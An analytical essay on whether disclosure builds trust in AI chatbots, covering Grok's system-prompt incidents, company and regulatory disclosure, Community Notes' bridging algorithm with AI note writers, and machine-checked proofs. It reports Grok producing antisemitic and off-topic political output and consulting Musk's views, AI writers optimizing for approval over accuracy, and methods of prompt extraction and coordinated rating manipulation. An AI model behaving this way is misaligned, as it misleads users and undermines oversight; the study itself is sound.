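In February 2025, users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, which xAI let anyone read. The line told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reports that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone, and that xAI reversed it after people complained. Disclosure worked well here because users could read the instruction themselves and didn't have to infer a bias from hundreds of test questions.

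On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, that person got around xAI's review process. xAI promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and said it would publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

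Outsiders soon began to argue about the published prompts. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about a new instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased. That same day in July, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". The software developer Simon Willison, in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, first guessed that this instruction and another encouraging well-supported "politically incorrect" claims were the cause.

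xAI's own explanation was different. A code update on 7 July had added a set of old instructions to Grok's input, and they stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One of them told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this text appeared nowhere in the published history, which xAI updated by hand. An expert reading the published prompt had therefore blamed the wrong lines, because the ones xAI blamed weren't there.

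The fourth fault appeared that week in a new model, Grok 4. When Willison (2025, *Grok*) asked it which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict, it searched for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. The Decoder reports similar searches on abortion and immigration. Nothing in the system prompt or the search tool's instructions mentioned Musk. Willison's best guess was that the model could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, so it looked up his opinion when asked for its own. xAI gave much the same explanation, then added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its "independent analysis". Willison (2025) found the line in the public repository. Outsiders could see this attempted repair because xAI published the prompt, although the prompt hadn't revealed the fault.

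### What the companies publish now

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024. Its *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search use other versions, which Anthropic doesn't publish. This is a large gap for anyone who wants to know how Claude answers questions about current events.

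The published versions are still informative. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared the prompts for two successive models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The newer prompt has a long section against reproducing lyrics, which Anthropic added within days of the news that two music publishers were suing it. The newer prompt also drops rules against inviting users to continue the conversation, which matters to anyone worried about dependence on chatbots.

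OpenAI publishes its behaviour policy, the Model Spec, and has put it in the public domain. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says OpenAI commits never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, and to optimise answers for users' benefit, not revenue. But OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's main system prompt, so outsiders can't check the first commitment directly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced a January change to the prompt that made one model more conversational, but didn't include the text.

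The same notes disclose a change that would not have appeared in any prompt. In January, OpenAI accidentally reduced one model's thinking time on the "Extended" setting, and restored it on 4 February. An auditor who tested that setting before the fix might have measured a weaker tool than the one people used afterwards.

Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Google published no system prompts for its leading models, and credited xAI with regularly releasing Grok's. But in April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab publishing the prompts for its chat products. He may have left out xAI because it had not updated its prompt repository recently. SourcePulse's undated page *grok-prompts* lists the last update as six months old, when the repository was about a year old.

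| | System prompt | Behaviour policy | Record of changes | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One version of the core prompt | A long "constitution" | Dated prompts for each model | Said in February 2026 that Claude would carry no ads |
| OpenAI | Not for ChatGPT | Model Spec | Dated notes on models and the Model Spec | Began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, and says they don't influence answers |
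| Google | No | Short guidelines for its Gemini app | Product release notes | Sells ads in its AI search features |
| xAI | Published, but possibly out of date | Nothing comparable | History of its prompt repository | Musk announced plans in 2025 to sell placement in Grok's suggestions |

Who controls these companies is mostly public knowledge. Musk controls xAI, which makes Grok, and Alphabet owns Google. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, in which Microsoft holds a large stake, and Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic. But a user who asks Grok about Tesla, Musk's car company, has to remember the connection, because it is reported in business articles rather than next to the answer.

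### Which rules reach chatbots

Most disclosure rules either don't cover the chatbots the public uses or don't let the public see what the companies disclose.

| Rule | What companies disclose | To whom | Does it reach public chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order and guidance | Policies and model summaries, sometimes system prompts | The agency buying the model | Only if an agency buys the model |
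| EU AI Act | That users are dealing with an AI, and a summary of the training data | The public | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Intended behaviour and the system prompt | The EU's AI Office | Yes, for the most capable models of companies that signed |
| European Media Freedom Act | Owners and income from state advertising | The public | Probably not |

The American order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments, but the order allows such judgments when the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications, evaluations or other documents.

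The guidance that followed asks for less than the order might suggest. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to request an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, help for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies that want more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the tool, may also request system prompts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter to apply it to its own purchasing.

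A stricter rule may follow. In *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the General Services Administration asked for comments on the draft clause by August. According to Pullin and colleagues, the clause would require contractors to "ensure" neutrality, where an earlier draft required only commercial efforts. It would also let the government test models without warning, using questions it need not reveal in advance. Such tests would help catch a model that doesn't behave as its documents describe.

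Lawfare objects that neutrality and truthfulness are hard to enforce, partly because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Repeated testing can deal with that randomness, but it can't settle which views count as ideological. The 2025 order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma. The latest draft clause drops that reference, and another administration could choose a different example.

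The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In the official template, they list the main web domains they copied from, which could show that a model learned little from, say, Portuguese medical sites. Signatories to the EU's code of practice also commit to reporting a model's instructions, including which principles it should follow, how it should prioritise them, which topics it should refuse and what its system prompt contains. But they report this to the regulator, so users don't benefit unless the regulator acts on it.

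Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has required news organisations to name owners who can influence their strategic decisions and to publish how much they earn from state advertising. The Act covers services whose main purpose is to provide programmes or press publications under someone's editorial responsibility, so it probably doesn't cover general chatbots. A similar rule for chatbots could require companies to disclose their controlling owners, large investors, payments to and from publishers, and income from governments and advertisers. Disclosure would cost the companies little, since they already have this information.

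### Disclosed, therefore trustworthy?

When a company publishes its AI tool's instructions, this supports trust only if the published text is the one in use, the text determines how the tool behaves, somebody can judge whether the instructions are good, and they are good. A newspaper that admits it prints whatever its owner wants is transparent, but readers still shouldn't rely on it for news about the owner.

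A change log can't prove that the published prompt is the one in use, because the company writes the log. Outsiders can ask a chatbot to recite its prompt. When several attempts to extract the instructions for ChatGPT's study mode produced the same text, Willison took it as a good sign. He also showed that GPT-5 was receiving hidden text through OpenAI's developer interface, since the model could give the date when the user hadn't supplied it. Another user extracted what looked like the rest of the hidden text, including a setting for answer length.

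A prompt extracted from a model may not be the one it runs on, though. When a user seemed to have extracted the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok, Willison noted that the model might have found ordinary Grok 4's prompt in a web search. Probing can also miss changes that few people receive. If a company gives an altered prompt to 1% of users, and 100 volunteers each check their own account, there is a 37% chance that none of them will see it. With 300 volunteers, the chance falls to 5%.

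Cryptography could provide better evidence. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text, and changing even a comma produces a different one. The company would publish the hash of each prompt. A security chip in its server would then sign a statement of which software and prompt the machine had loaded, and the user's app wouldn't connect if they didn't match the published record. This is called attestation, and Apple announced a system like this in 2024 for the software on its AI servers. Attestation would have to cover every program that can add text to a conversation, since xAI traced its antisemitism scandal to instructions added by other code. Users would also have to trust the chip's maker.

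The text of a prompt sometimes determines a model's behaviour almost word for word. In one example in Fable 5.1's prompt, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude is supposed to decline to draw Sonic and offer a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison made the same request, he also got a skateboarding axolotl.

Grok's searches for Musk's opinions show that a model can also do things that aren't in its prompt. According to Maginative, Musk said he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A commenter quoted by Willison argued that other companies' models would not have turned antisemitic after a small change to their prompts. If so, xAI's training was at least part of the cause.

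Developers can also give a model instructions through training. In late 2025 Richard Weiss, an outsider, got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values that wasn't in its system prompt. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that Anthropic confirmed it had used the document in training and published a full version in January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. The constitution is more than ten times as long as the system prompt Anthropic had published for the model, so people who had read only the prompt had missed most of the written guidance.

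A behaviour policy doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it either. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, which it usually writes up to three months ahead of them. Training can lag behind the document, accidentally teach the wrong lesson or fail to cover unusual situations. OpenAI has released tests that compare its models with the Model Spec, and outsiders can also test models against a published policy.

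Researchers can also test individual instructions. Anthropic doesn't apply its published prompts to its developer interface, so a researcher can send the same 500 questions through that interface with and without a particular line of a prompt and measure how the answers differ. The flip tests described earlier would show whether a line about political balance has any effect.

O'Neill objects that transparency only makes information available, which does not support trust unless the audience can also find, understand and judge that information. Claude's constitution is roughly 26,000 words long and would take most people nearly two hours to read, but they would not learn from it how often Claude gets voting deadlines wrong.

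Even a single line of a prompt can be hard to interpret. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president. Willison explains that without this line, the model's outdated knowledge could lead it to deny that he was president. A reader who didn't know this could mistake the line for a political instruction. Anthropic removed the line for a later model, which had more recent training data.

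Specialists can do some of this work for everyone else. Willison keeps a public archive of Anthropic's prompts, with a plain-language summary of each change. He has an OpenAI model write the summaries because he doesn't trust Claude to describe its own instructions. His archive makes the disclosures more useful, but people who rely on it depend on a volunteer's interest and judgement.

O'Neill has also warned that people write more evasively when they know everything will become public. An AI company under pressure to publish its system prompt could keep the prompt bland and put anything controversial into training, where outsiders would find it harder to see.

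### Does disclosure raise trust or lower it?

Direct experiments on published system prompts are hard to find, but research on other disclosures suggests that disclosure could raise or lower trust. In a 2016 study, René Kizilcec gave 103 students in an online course different amounts of information about how their grades had been adjusted. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the grading system less, unless they received an explanation of the procedure. That benefit disappeared when they also saw the raw scores and the calculation.

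Disclosure can lower trust in honest people. Across 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people who admitted using AI in their work were trusted less than people who said nothing. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use, so disclosure still makes sense for anyone who expects to be caught. A company that thinks nobody will find its hidden instructions has less reason to publish them.

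In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The estimators discounted the advice too little, and their estimates were worse than when they didn't know about the conflict. A label such as "this answer may favour our advertisers" could fail in the same way if the company took it as permission to favour them more and users barely discounted the answer.

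### The case for secrecy

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of these layers private. A list of what a model must refuse shows attackers where to look for gaps. Competitors can copy a prompt that took months to refine, and website owners can exploit published ranking rules to push their own pages into answers. The American draft clause partly allows for this by exempting trade secrets from the duty to provide documents, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

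The security argument for keeping system prompts secret is fairly weak. Determined users often extract them anyway, so secrecy mostly keeps the text from people who wouldn't know how to try. Before the scandals of May and July, Babuschkin said that users should be able to see what xAI asks Grok to do. Anthropic has published system prompts for more than two years, which suggests that the drawbacks are tolerable. When the policy began, ITPro reported that it was partly an attempt to gain an edge over competitors such as OpenAI.

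Secrecy is easier to defend for ranking rules and safety filters, because publishing them would help people defeat them. An independent auditor could still give the public some assurance by reading the rules in confidence and publishing an opinion of them together with their hash. If the company attested to what its servers were running, anyone could check whether it was still using the rules the auditor had read.

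## Approval by people who usually disagree

If an auditor privately reviews a company's rules and declares them fair, people who distrust the auditor's politics may not accept the verdict. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, has this problem with conservatives. Bridging-based ranking avoids relying on a single judge. It ranks items by approval from people who usually disagree, rather than by total approval. Polis, an online public consultation tool, uses this idea to find statements that opposing groups agree on. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" (2024) drafted statements that a divided group could support.

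The biggest test so far is Community Notes, which X (then Twitter) launched in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check how it works. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) says the company first built its own version from X's code.

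### How the algorithm works

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the core model. A rating of "helpful" now counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and the model predicts each rating as

predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint).

The program finds the values that best fit all the ratings, without any data on raters' politics, and people who repeatedly disagree about the same notes get opposite viewpoints. In practice, raters with negative viewpoint values mostly lean left and those with positive values mostly lean right. On a graph of a note's ratings against its raters' viewpoints, the note's viewpoint is the slope of the fitted line, and its quality sets the line's height at the centre.

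In an invented example, 80 raters lean left (viewpoint −1) and 20 lean right (viewpoint +1). The overall mean is 0.25, and every rater has a leniency of zero.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 95% | 75% |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 15% | 75% |
| All raters who find it helpful | 79% | 75% |
| Note viewpoint | −0.40 | 0 |
| Note quality | 0.30 | 0.50 |

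These values reproduce the ratings. For Note A, the model predicts 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.95 for the left and 0.25 + 0.30 − 0.40 = 0.15 for the right. A simple vote would favour Note A, but X requires a quality of at least 0.40, so only Note B passes.

That threshold dates from 2022, and *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that the core model still uses it. The note's viewpoint must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and there are several other checks. Since November 2025, X has used a second model that can approve notes with fewer ratings.

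The example leaves out the program's penalty on high quality values, which is five times as heavy as its penalty on strong viewpoints. Because of this difference, the program explains as much as it can by viewpoint before it credits a note with quality. The penalty works as if every note started with about nine ratings that showed no quality. A note with 100 ratings needs an unpenalised quality of about 0.44 to pass, but one with only ten ratings needs 0.76. Note B would need at least 36 ratings. The penalty protects X from showing a note because of a few lucky or coordinated ratings, but it also holds back good notes that few people have rated.

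### What the notes achieve

The notes that X shows seem to be accurate, at least on one medical topic. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which medical professionals judged 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. But there are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines, and accuracy could be lower for notes about a politician's record or a war.

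Notes also change what people believe and share. Twitter's researchers ran survey experiments in which some users saw a misleading tweet alone and others saw it with a note. In the December 2021 round, which had 7,387 respondents, notes chosen by bridging made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by a supermajority vote. In a later round, the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. When Twitter randomly showed or hid notes during normal use, people who could see them were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post.

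Later researchers could not control what people saw. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues compared each post that received a note with a "synthetic control", a blend of other posts that had spread in the same way until then. Reposts fell by 46% once the note appeared. The effect on a post's total spread is much smaller because notes have usually arrived late. If 80% of the reposts have already happened, cutting the rest by 46% reduces the total by only about 9%.

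In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (2024), Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. Some participants saw misleading posts with a plain warning from experts or from the community, and others saw them with real notes from X. People on both sides of politics trusted the notes more than the plain warnings, most likely because the notes explained what was wrong. The experiment had no group that saw explanations written by experts, so it can't show that people trusted the notes because of who had approved them.

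Bridging also doesn't guarantee equal approval from both sides. In Twitter's surveys, nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. Bridging still narrowed the gap compared with simpler methods, raising the notes' perceived helpfulness by about ten percentage points among Republicans and three among Democrats.

### Most notes never appear

According to Laprevotte's figures, X showed about 11% of the notes that people and AI systems wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. Meta has reported showing 6% of the notes proposed on its platforms. Some of the notes that weren't shown are bad or unnecessary, but many just lack ratings. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that passed every other check in the core model and failed only on quality. About a third would have passed with more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older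 notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from established contributors after the first day.

Notes that appear do so an average of 26 hours after the post. A few very slow notes probably raise that average, because half of the notes that get a verdict do so within about six hours of being written.

When a post has no note, readers therefore can't tell whether nobody thought the post needed correcting, nobody rated the correction, or the two sides disagreed about it.

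### AI systems that write notes

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues proposed letting AI write notes while only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Anyone can build one, but it has to pass three automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes before people see its work:

- At least 95% of the notes must have working links.
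- A classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse.
- A model trained on past ratings must predict that enough of them address the post's claim without giving an opinion.

None of these assesses whether a note is true. X leaves that to the raters, who see a label saying that AI wrote the note. X then sets each AI writer's daily limit based on how raters judge its notes. The writer's score is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by its total number of notes. The total excludes undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A writer that scores 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% can submit 500.

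Comparisons of AI and human writers have had different results. The first row below comes from R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, and the second from *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026). The third comes from *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, for which Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts.

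| | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute, September 2025 – March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues, February – May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker, November 2025 – January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The first two comparisons give AI an advantage, because AI writers can only work on posts that users have already flagged or questioned, while people also write notes on posts that hardly anyone sees. The third is unfair to AI, because Li and Bakker's AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings.

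Individual ratings avoid some of this trouble. Li and Bakker analysed 108,169 of them, on a scale from 0 to 1. Politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, left-leaning raters scored them higher by a similar amount, and right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two scores tied 71% of the time, and the AI note scored higher in 54% of the remaining comparisons.

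Raters were more likely to say that AI notes cited good sources, and less likely to call them biased, than human notes. But when raters found fault with a note, they said it wasn't needed 37% of the time for AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes. AI notes often drew this complaint because they had corrected a joke as if it were a serious claim. Raters marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often.

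Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok, describe their own AI writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed. Among posts with a note on display, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had no AI proposal at all, so people still write notes on posts that AI misses. The number of notes shown per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

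A less successful experiment, running since February 2026, has Grok draft "collaborative notes" and revise them using volunteers' suggestions. The revisions improve the notes, but De and colleagues found that only 1.8% were shown under a post. Each new version starts with no ratings, and most people who rated the first version never rated the second.

There are two reasons to be wary of these results. First, Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported in May that a handful of AI accounts were writing about half of the notes, so one developer's mistake can now spread widely. Second, SpaceXAI runs the platform, the scoring algorithm and the largest writer, which uses the same family of models that once searched for Musk's opinions before answering. However, the company has published the writer's code and says the writer gets no special access.

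The other reason is Goodhart's law. SpaceXAI trained its writer on notes that people had found helpful. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to win approval, and another deletes notes that get poor early ratings. A system like this will get better at winning approval whether or not its notes become more accurate. The vaccine study came before AI writers, so its 97% figure does not apply to their notes.

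### Vetting a whole tool

The quotas already amount to a test of whole tools, because each AI writer builds a public record of how often people who usually disagree approve of its work. R Street Institute calculated each writer's success rate, counting only notes that got a verdict. The seven busiest AI writers all scored above 86%, but two others scored 32% and 46%, below the human average of 69%.

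An evaluator could test chatbots in a similar way by recruiting a panel of people with opposed views. The evaluator would give the chatbots a few hundred questions that people actually ask about contested subjects, remove the chatbots' names from the answers, and ask ten randomly chosen panelists from each side to rate each answer. This would avoid two weaknesses of Community Notes, where volunteers choose what to rate and many notes get too few ratings. X already occasionally shows users a random note to rate.

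The panel has to judge the answers one by one. Suppose a chatbot gives answers that please only the left on half the questions and only the right on the other half. Each side approves 50% of the answers, which looks balanced, but no answer has the approval of both. A better score is the share of answers that win a majority on each side. The evaluator also has to choose which groups to treat as the sides. Left and right might work for questions about American taxes, but a panel on Kashmir needs Indians and Pakistanis.

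The study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall described earlier comes closest to a full trial. Republicans and Democrats both saw a left-leaning slant in most models' answers. Their agreement is more persuasive than a complaint from Republicans alone, because Democrats had less reason to see a left-leaning slant. But the researchers asked about slant, and an answer without slant can still be wrong.

They also found that models told to be neutral gave more ambivalent answers, which people saw as less slanted. For questions about values, this may be an improvement. But a chatbot trained to please such a panel could learn to say "experts disagree" when they don't. To discourage this, the panel could also rate whether each answer was useful, and the evaluator could include questions with clear answers that one side dislikes.

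Some developers would like to replace human raters with simulated ones. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes "Supernotes", in which AI combines existing notes and a model of a politically mixed jury picks the best version. Contributors rated Supernotes above the best human notes. Simulated juries cost little to run, which makes proposals like "community notes for everything", from Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), more practical. But a simulated jury only predicts approval, and it could be wrong about a new subject where people haven't rated anything yet.

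### Does approval from both sides mean it's true?

Goldman's ratio for agreement among experts also works here if we replace an expert's assertion with approval by both sides. This table uses invented chances and treats the two sides' judgments as independent.

| Situation | Both approve if true | Both approve if false | Approval multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has a stake, and each makes its own mistakes | 80% × 80% = 64% | 40% × 40% = 16% | 4 |
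| The left wants the claim to be true | 90% × 70% = 63% | 90% × 10% = 9% | 7 |
| Both sides share a mistaken belief | 80% × 80% = 64% | 80% × 80% = 64% | 1 |
| The right rejects the claim either way | 90% × 10% = 9% | 30% × 10% = 3% | 3 |

Bridging works best in the second case. The left approves of the claim whether or not it is true, so all the evidence comes from the right, which has a motive to look for faults. A politically mixed panel is useful mainly because someone on it usually wants to prove the answer wrong.

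That advantage disappears when both sides make the same mistake. In early 2003, most Americans in both parties believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A bipartisan panel would have rated a chatbot that repeated this belief above one that correctly denied it.

When one side rejects the truth, approval from both sides is still decent evidence that a claim is true, but true claims rarely get it. In the last row, a true claim fails 91% of the time and a false one fails 97% of the time, so failure is almost no evidence that a claim is false. Many Republicans do not accept that Joe Biden legitimately won the 2020 election, and a chatbot shouldn't be marked down for saying that he did. Community Notes has the same problem with politics. According to the R Street Institute, X showed only 5.7% of human-written notes on political subjects, compared with 8.9% of human-written notes overall.

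Bridging can still produce uneven results. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) found that notes approved by people with different viewpoints flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, though Republicans were not noticeably overrepresented among X's users. This is harder to dismiss as bias than a similar finding from professional fact-checkers, because right-leaning raters had to approve the notes too. The true ratio could be higher or lower, since volunteers choose which posts to write about and notes that only one side likes don't count.

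Sometimes neither side knows enough to tell whether an answer is right. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a heart drug, a panel of ten conservatives and ten progressives will probably approve of it as readily as the right dose. They may judge by appearances instead, and experiments described earlier found that even irrelevant citations raise trust. AI notes contain 2.2 links on average and human notes 1.4, so some of the AI notes' popularity could come from looking well researched. Li and Bakker did find that their AI writer cited sources with better ratings for factual reporting, but a good source doesn't always support what the note says.

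### Coordinated rating

People can also rate dishonestly. Columbia Journalism Review describes how the account Shadow of Ezra posted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. A note refuting it earned a "helpful" rating in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram followers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost that rating. The timing doesn't prove that the followers caused this, but researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and one other.

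Pushing a bad note through takes more planning. A group can build up rating histories that place its members on opposite sides, then all approve the same note. In *Gaming Consensus* (2026), Selvam, Baxter and colleagues used X's real data to estimate that fewer than ten such ratings could lift up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. They tested only the core model, without X's other defences, and say they have since added protections against this.

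They also found that rating a note "not helpful" can raise its score. The model fits a line to the note's ratings, plotted against the raters' viewpoints, and the line's height at the centre is the note's quality score. If most of the raters are on the left, a bad rating from the far left tilts the line, which can raise it at the centre.

Stopping one kind of attack can make another easier. Laprevotte proposes showing a note once its support is at least as strong as that of notes X has already shown, judged on several measures. Adding this rule to X's present system would reduce the share of targeted notes that a single established account could suppress from 24% to 6%, but increase the share that five accounts could promote from 4% to 18%.

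A recruited panel is much harder to manipulate, because the evaluator chooses the raters and they don't know in advance which answers they will see. But somebody has to pay the raters, and the public has to trust whoever picks them.

### Accuracy or legitimacy?

A defender of bridging could reply that cross-partisan approval measures legitimacy, not accuracy. Somebody has to decide which notes appear under a post, and many people would rather leave that to a politically mixed group of users than to a company or the government. A correction that half the country rejects as propaganda may do little good even if it is accurate.

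This is a good argument for using bridging to decide what a platform displays, but a weaker one for using it to certify a chatbot. Someone asking about a drug dose needs the right number, regardless of how many people would accept a wrong one. Even bridging's claim to legitimacy depends on who does the rating. De and colleagues found that the volunteers who rate collaborative notes are more polarised than other raters and have cast nearly four times as many ratings on average. Frequent raters from two camps may not represent the many people who belong to neither.

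Evaluators can test how well a panel's approval tracks accuracy by including answers that experts have already established as true or false. If both sides approve the same 60% of the true answers and the same 10% of the false ones, their joint approval multiplies the odds that an answer is true by six. If the rates are 60% and 50%, it multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and evaluators should report the result as a measure of acceptability rather than accuracy. The test is less reliable for questions that experts dispute, because the panel may judge those differently from questions with known answers.

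## Answers that can be checked without trusting their source

A panel of conservatives and progressives may approve a wrong drug dose because none of them can check it. But some answers come with material that lets people check them without knowing who or what produced them.

If a chatbot gives 83 and 97 as the prime factors of 8,051, anyone can confirm the answer with one multiplication. Finding the factors by dividing 8,051 by each prime number in order would take 23 attempts. The gap between finding and checking is much wider for large numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but much of the internet's encryption has long relied on nobody being able to recover the primes from the product.

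A good check is sound, meaning that false answers should not pass it. Multiplication is a perfectly sound check on the factors of 8,051, because a wrong pair never multiplies to that number. Most checks are less sound, and Goldman's ratio measures how much passing one raises the odds that an answer is true. If 98% of true answers pass and 1% of false ones do, passing multiplies those odds by 98. If 90% of false answers pass instead, it multiplies them by only 1.09.

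### Machine-checked proofs

Machine-checked proofs are the soundest way to check complicated claims. In Lean, a popular program for this, the definitions, theorem and proof are written in a formal language. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that a proof meant for people skips obvious steps, but a Lean proof must include every step. A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and what came before.

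An AI model can write the proof by any method, since only the kernel determines whether the proof is valid. The model's mistakes can cause the kernel to reject a proof of a true theorem, but not to accept a proof of a false one. The kernel might have bugs, but it is small enough for experts to inspect, and they can run the same proof through independent checkers. Lean now has a public benchmark that compares these checkers. Users should also check that the proof contains no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step, and adds no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

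In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted a proof of a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis had proposed in 2009, before he had understood the proof. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), by the startup PSI, its research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof-checking program Lean accepted it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson gave as his reasons for believing the proof that Lean had certified it and that human experts had read and understood it.

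Machine checking matters even more when a proof is too long to read. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, has 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at one line every two seconds, 40 hours a week, would take more than four and a half years. But people who trust Lean's kernel only have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

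### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

Even that short reading can go wrong. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) gives the example of the rule that the average of two non-negative numbers is at least the square root of their product. If an AI model stated the theorem only for numbers of at least 1, Lean would accept a correct proof, and a careless reader might not notice that the theorem leaves out numbers such as 0.5.

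Mickus and Petkevičius also audited a project seeking faster ways to multiply large numbers. The project's website marked five of its ten targets as "Proved", but only three of those proofs established the full claim. The other two covered special cases. AI models can help compare formal statements with the originals, but they make mistakes. In a test that Mickus and Petkevičius cite, about 18% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash passed were weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol passed no weakened statements, but it recognised only 52% of the good ones.

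Lean also doesn't check a written proof that accompanies the formal one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true statement with a faulty proof, which factorised x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked it to write the argument in Lean, it produced a correct proof using the right factors. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was correct.

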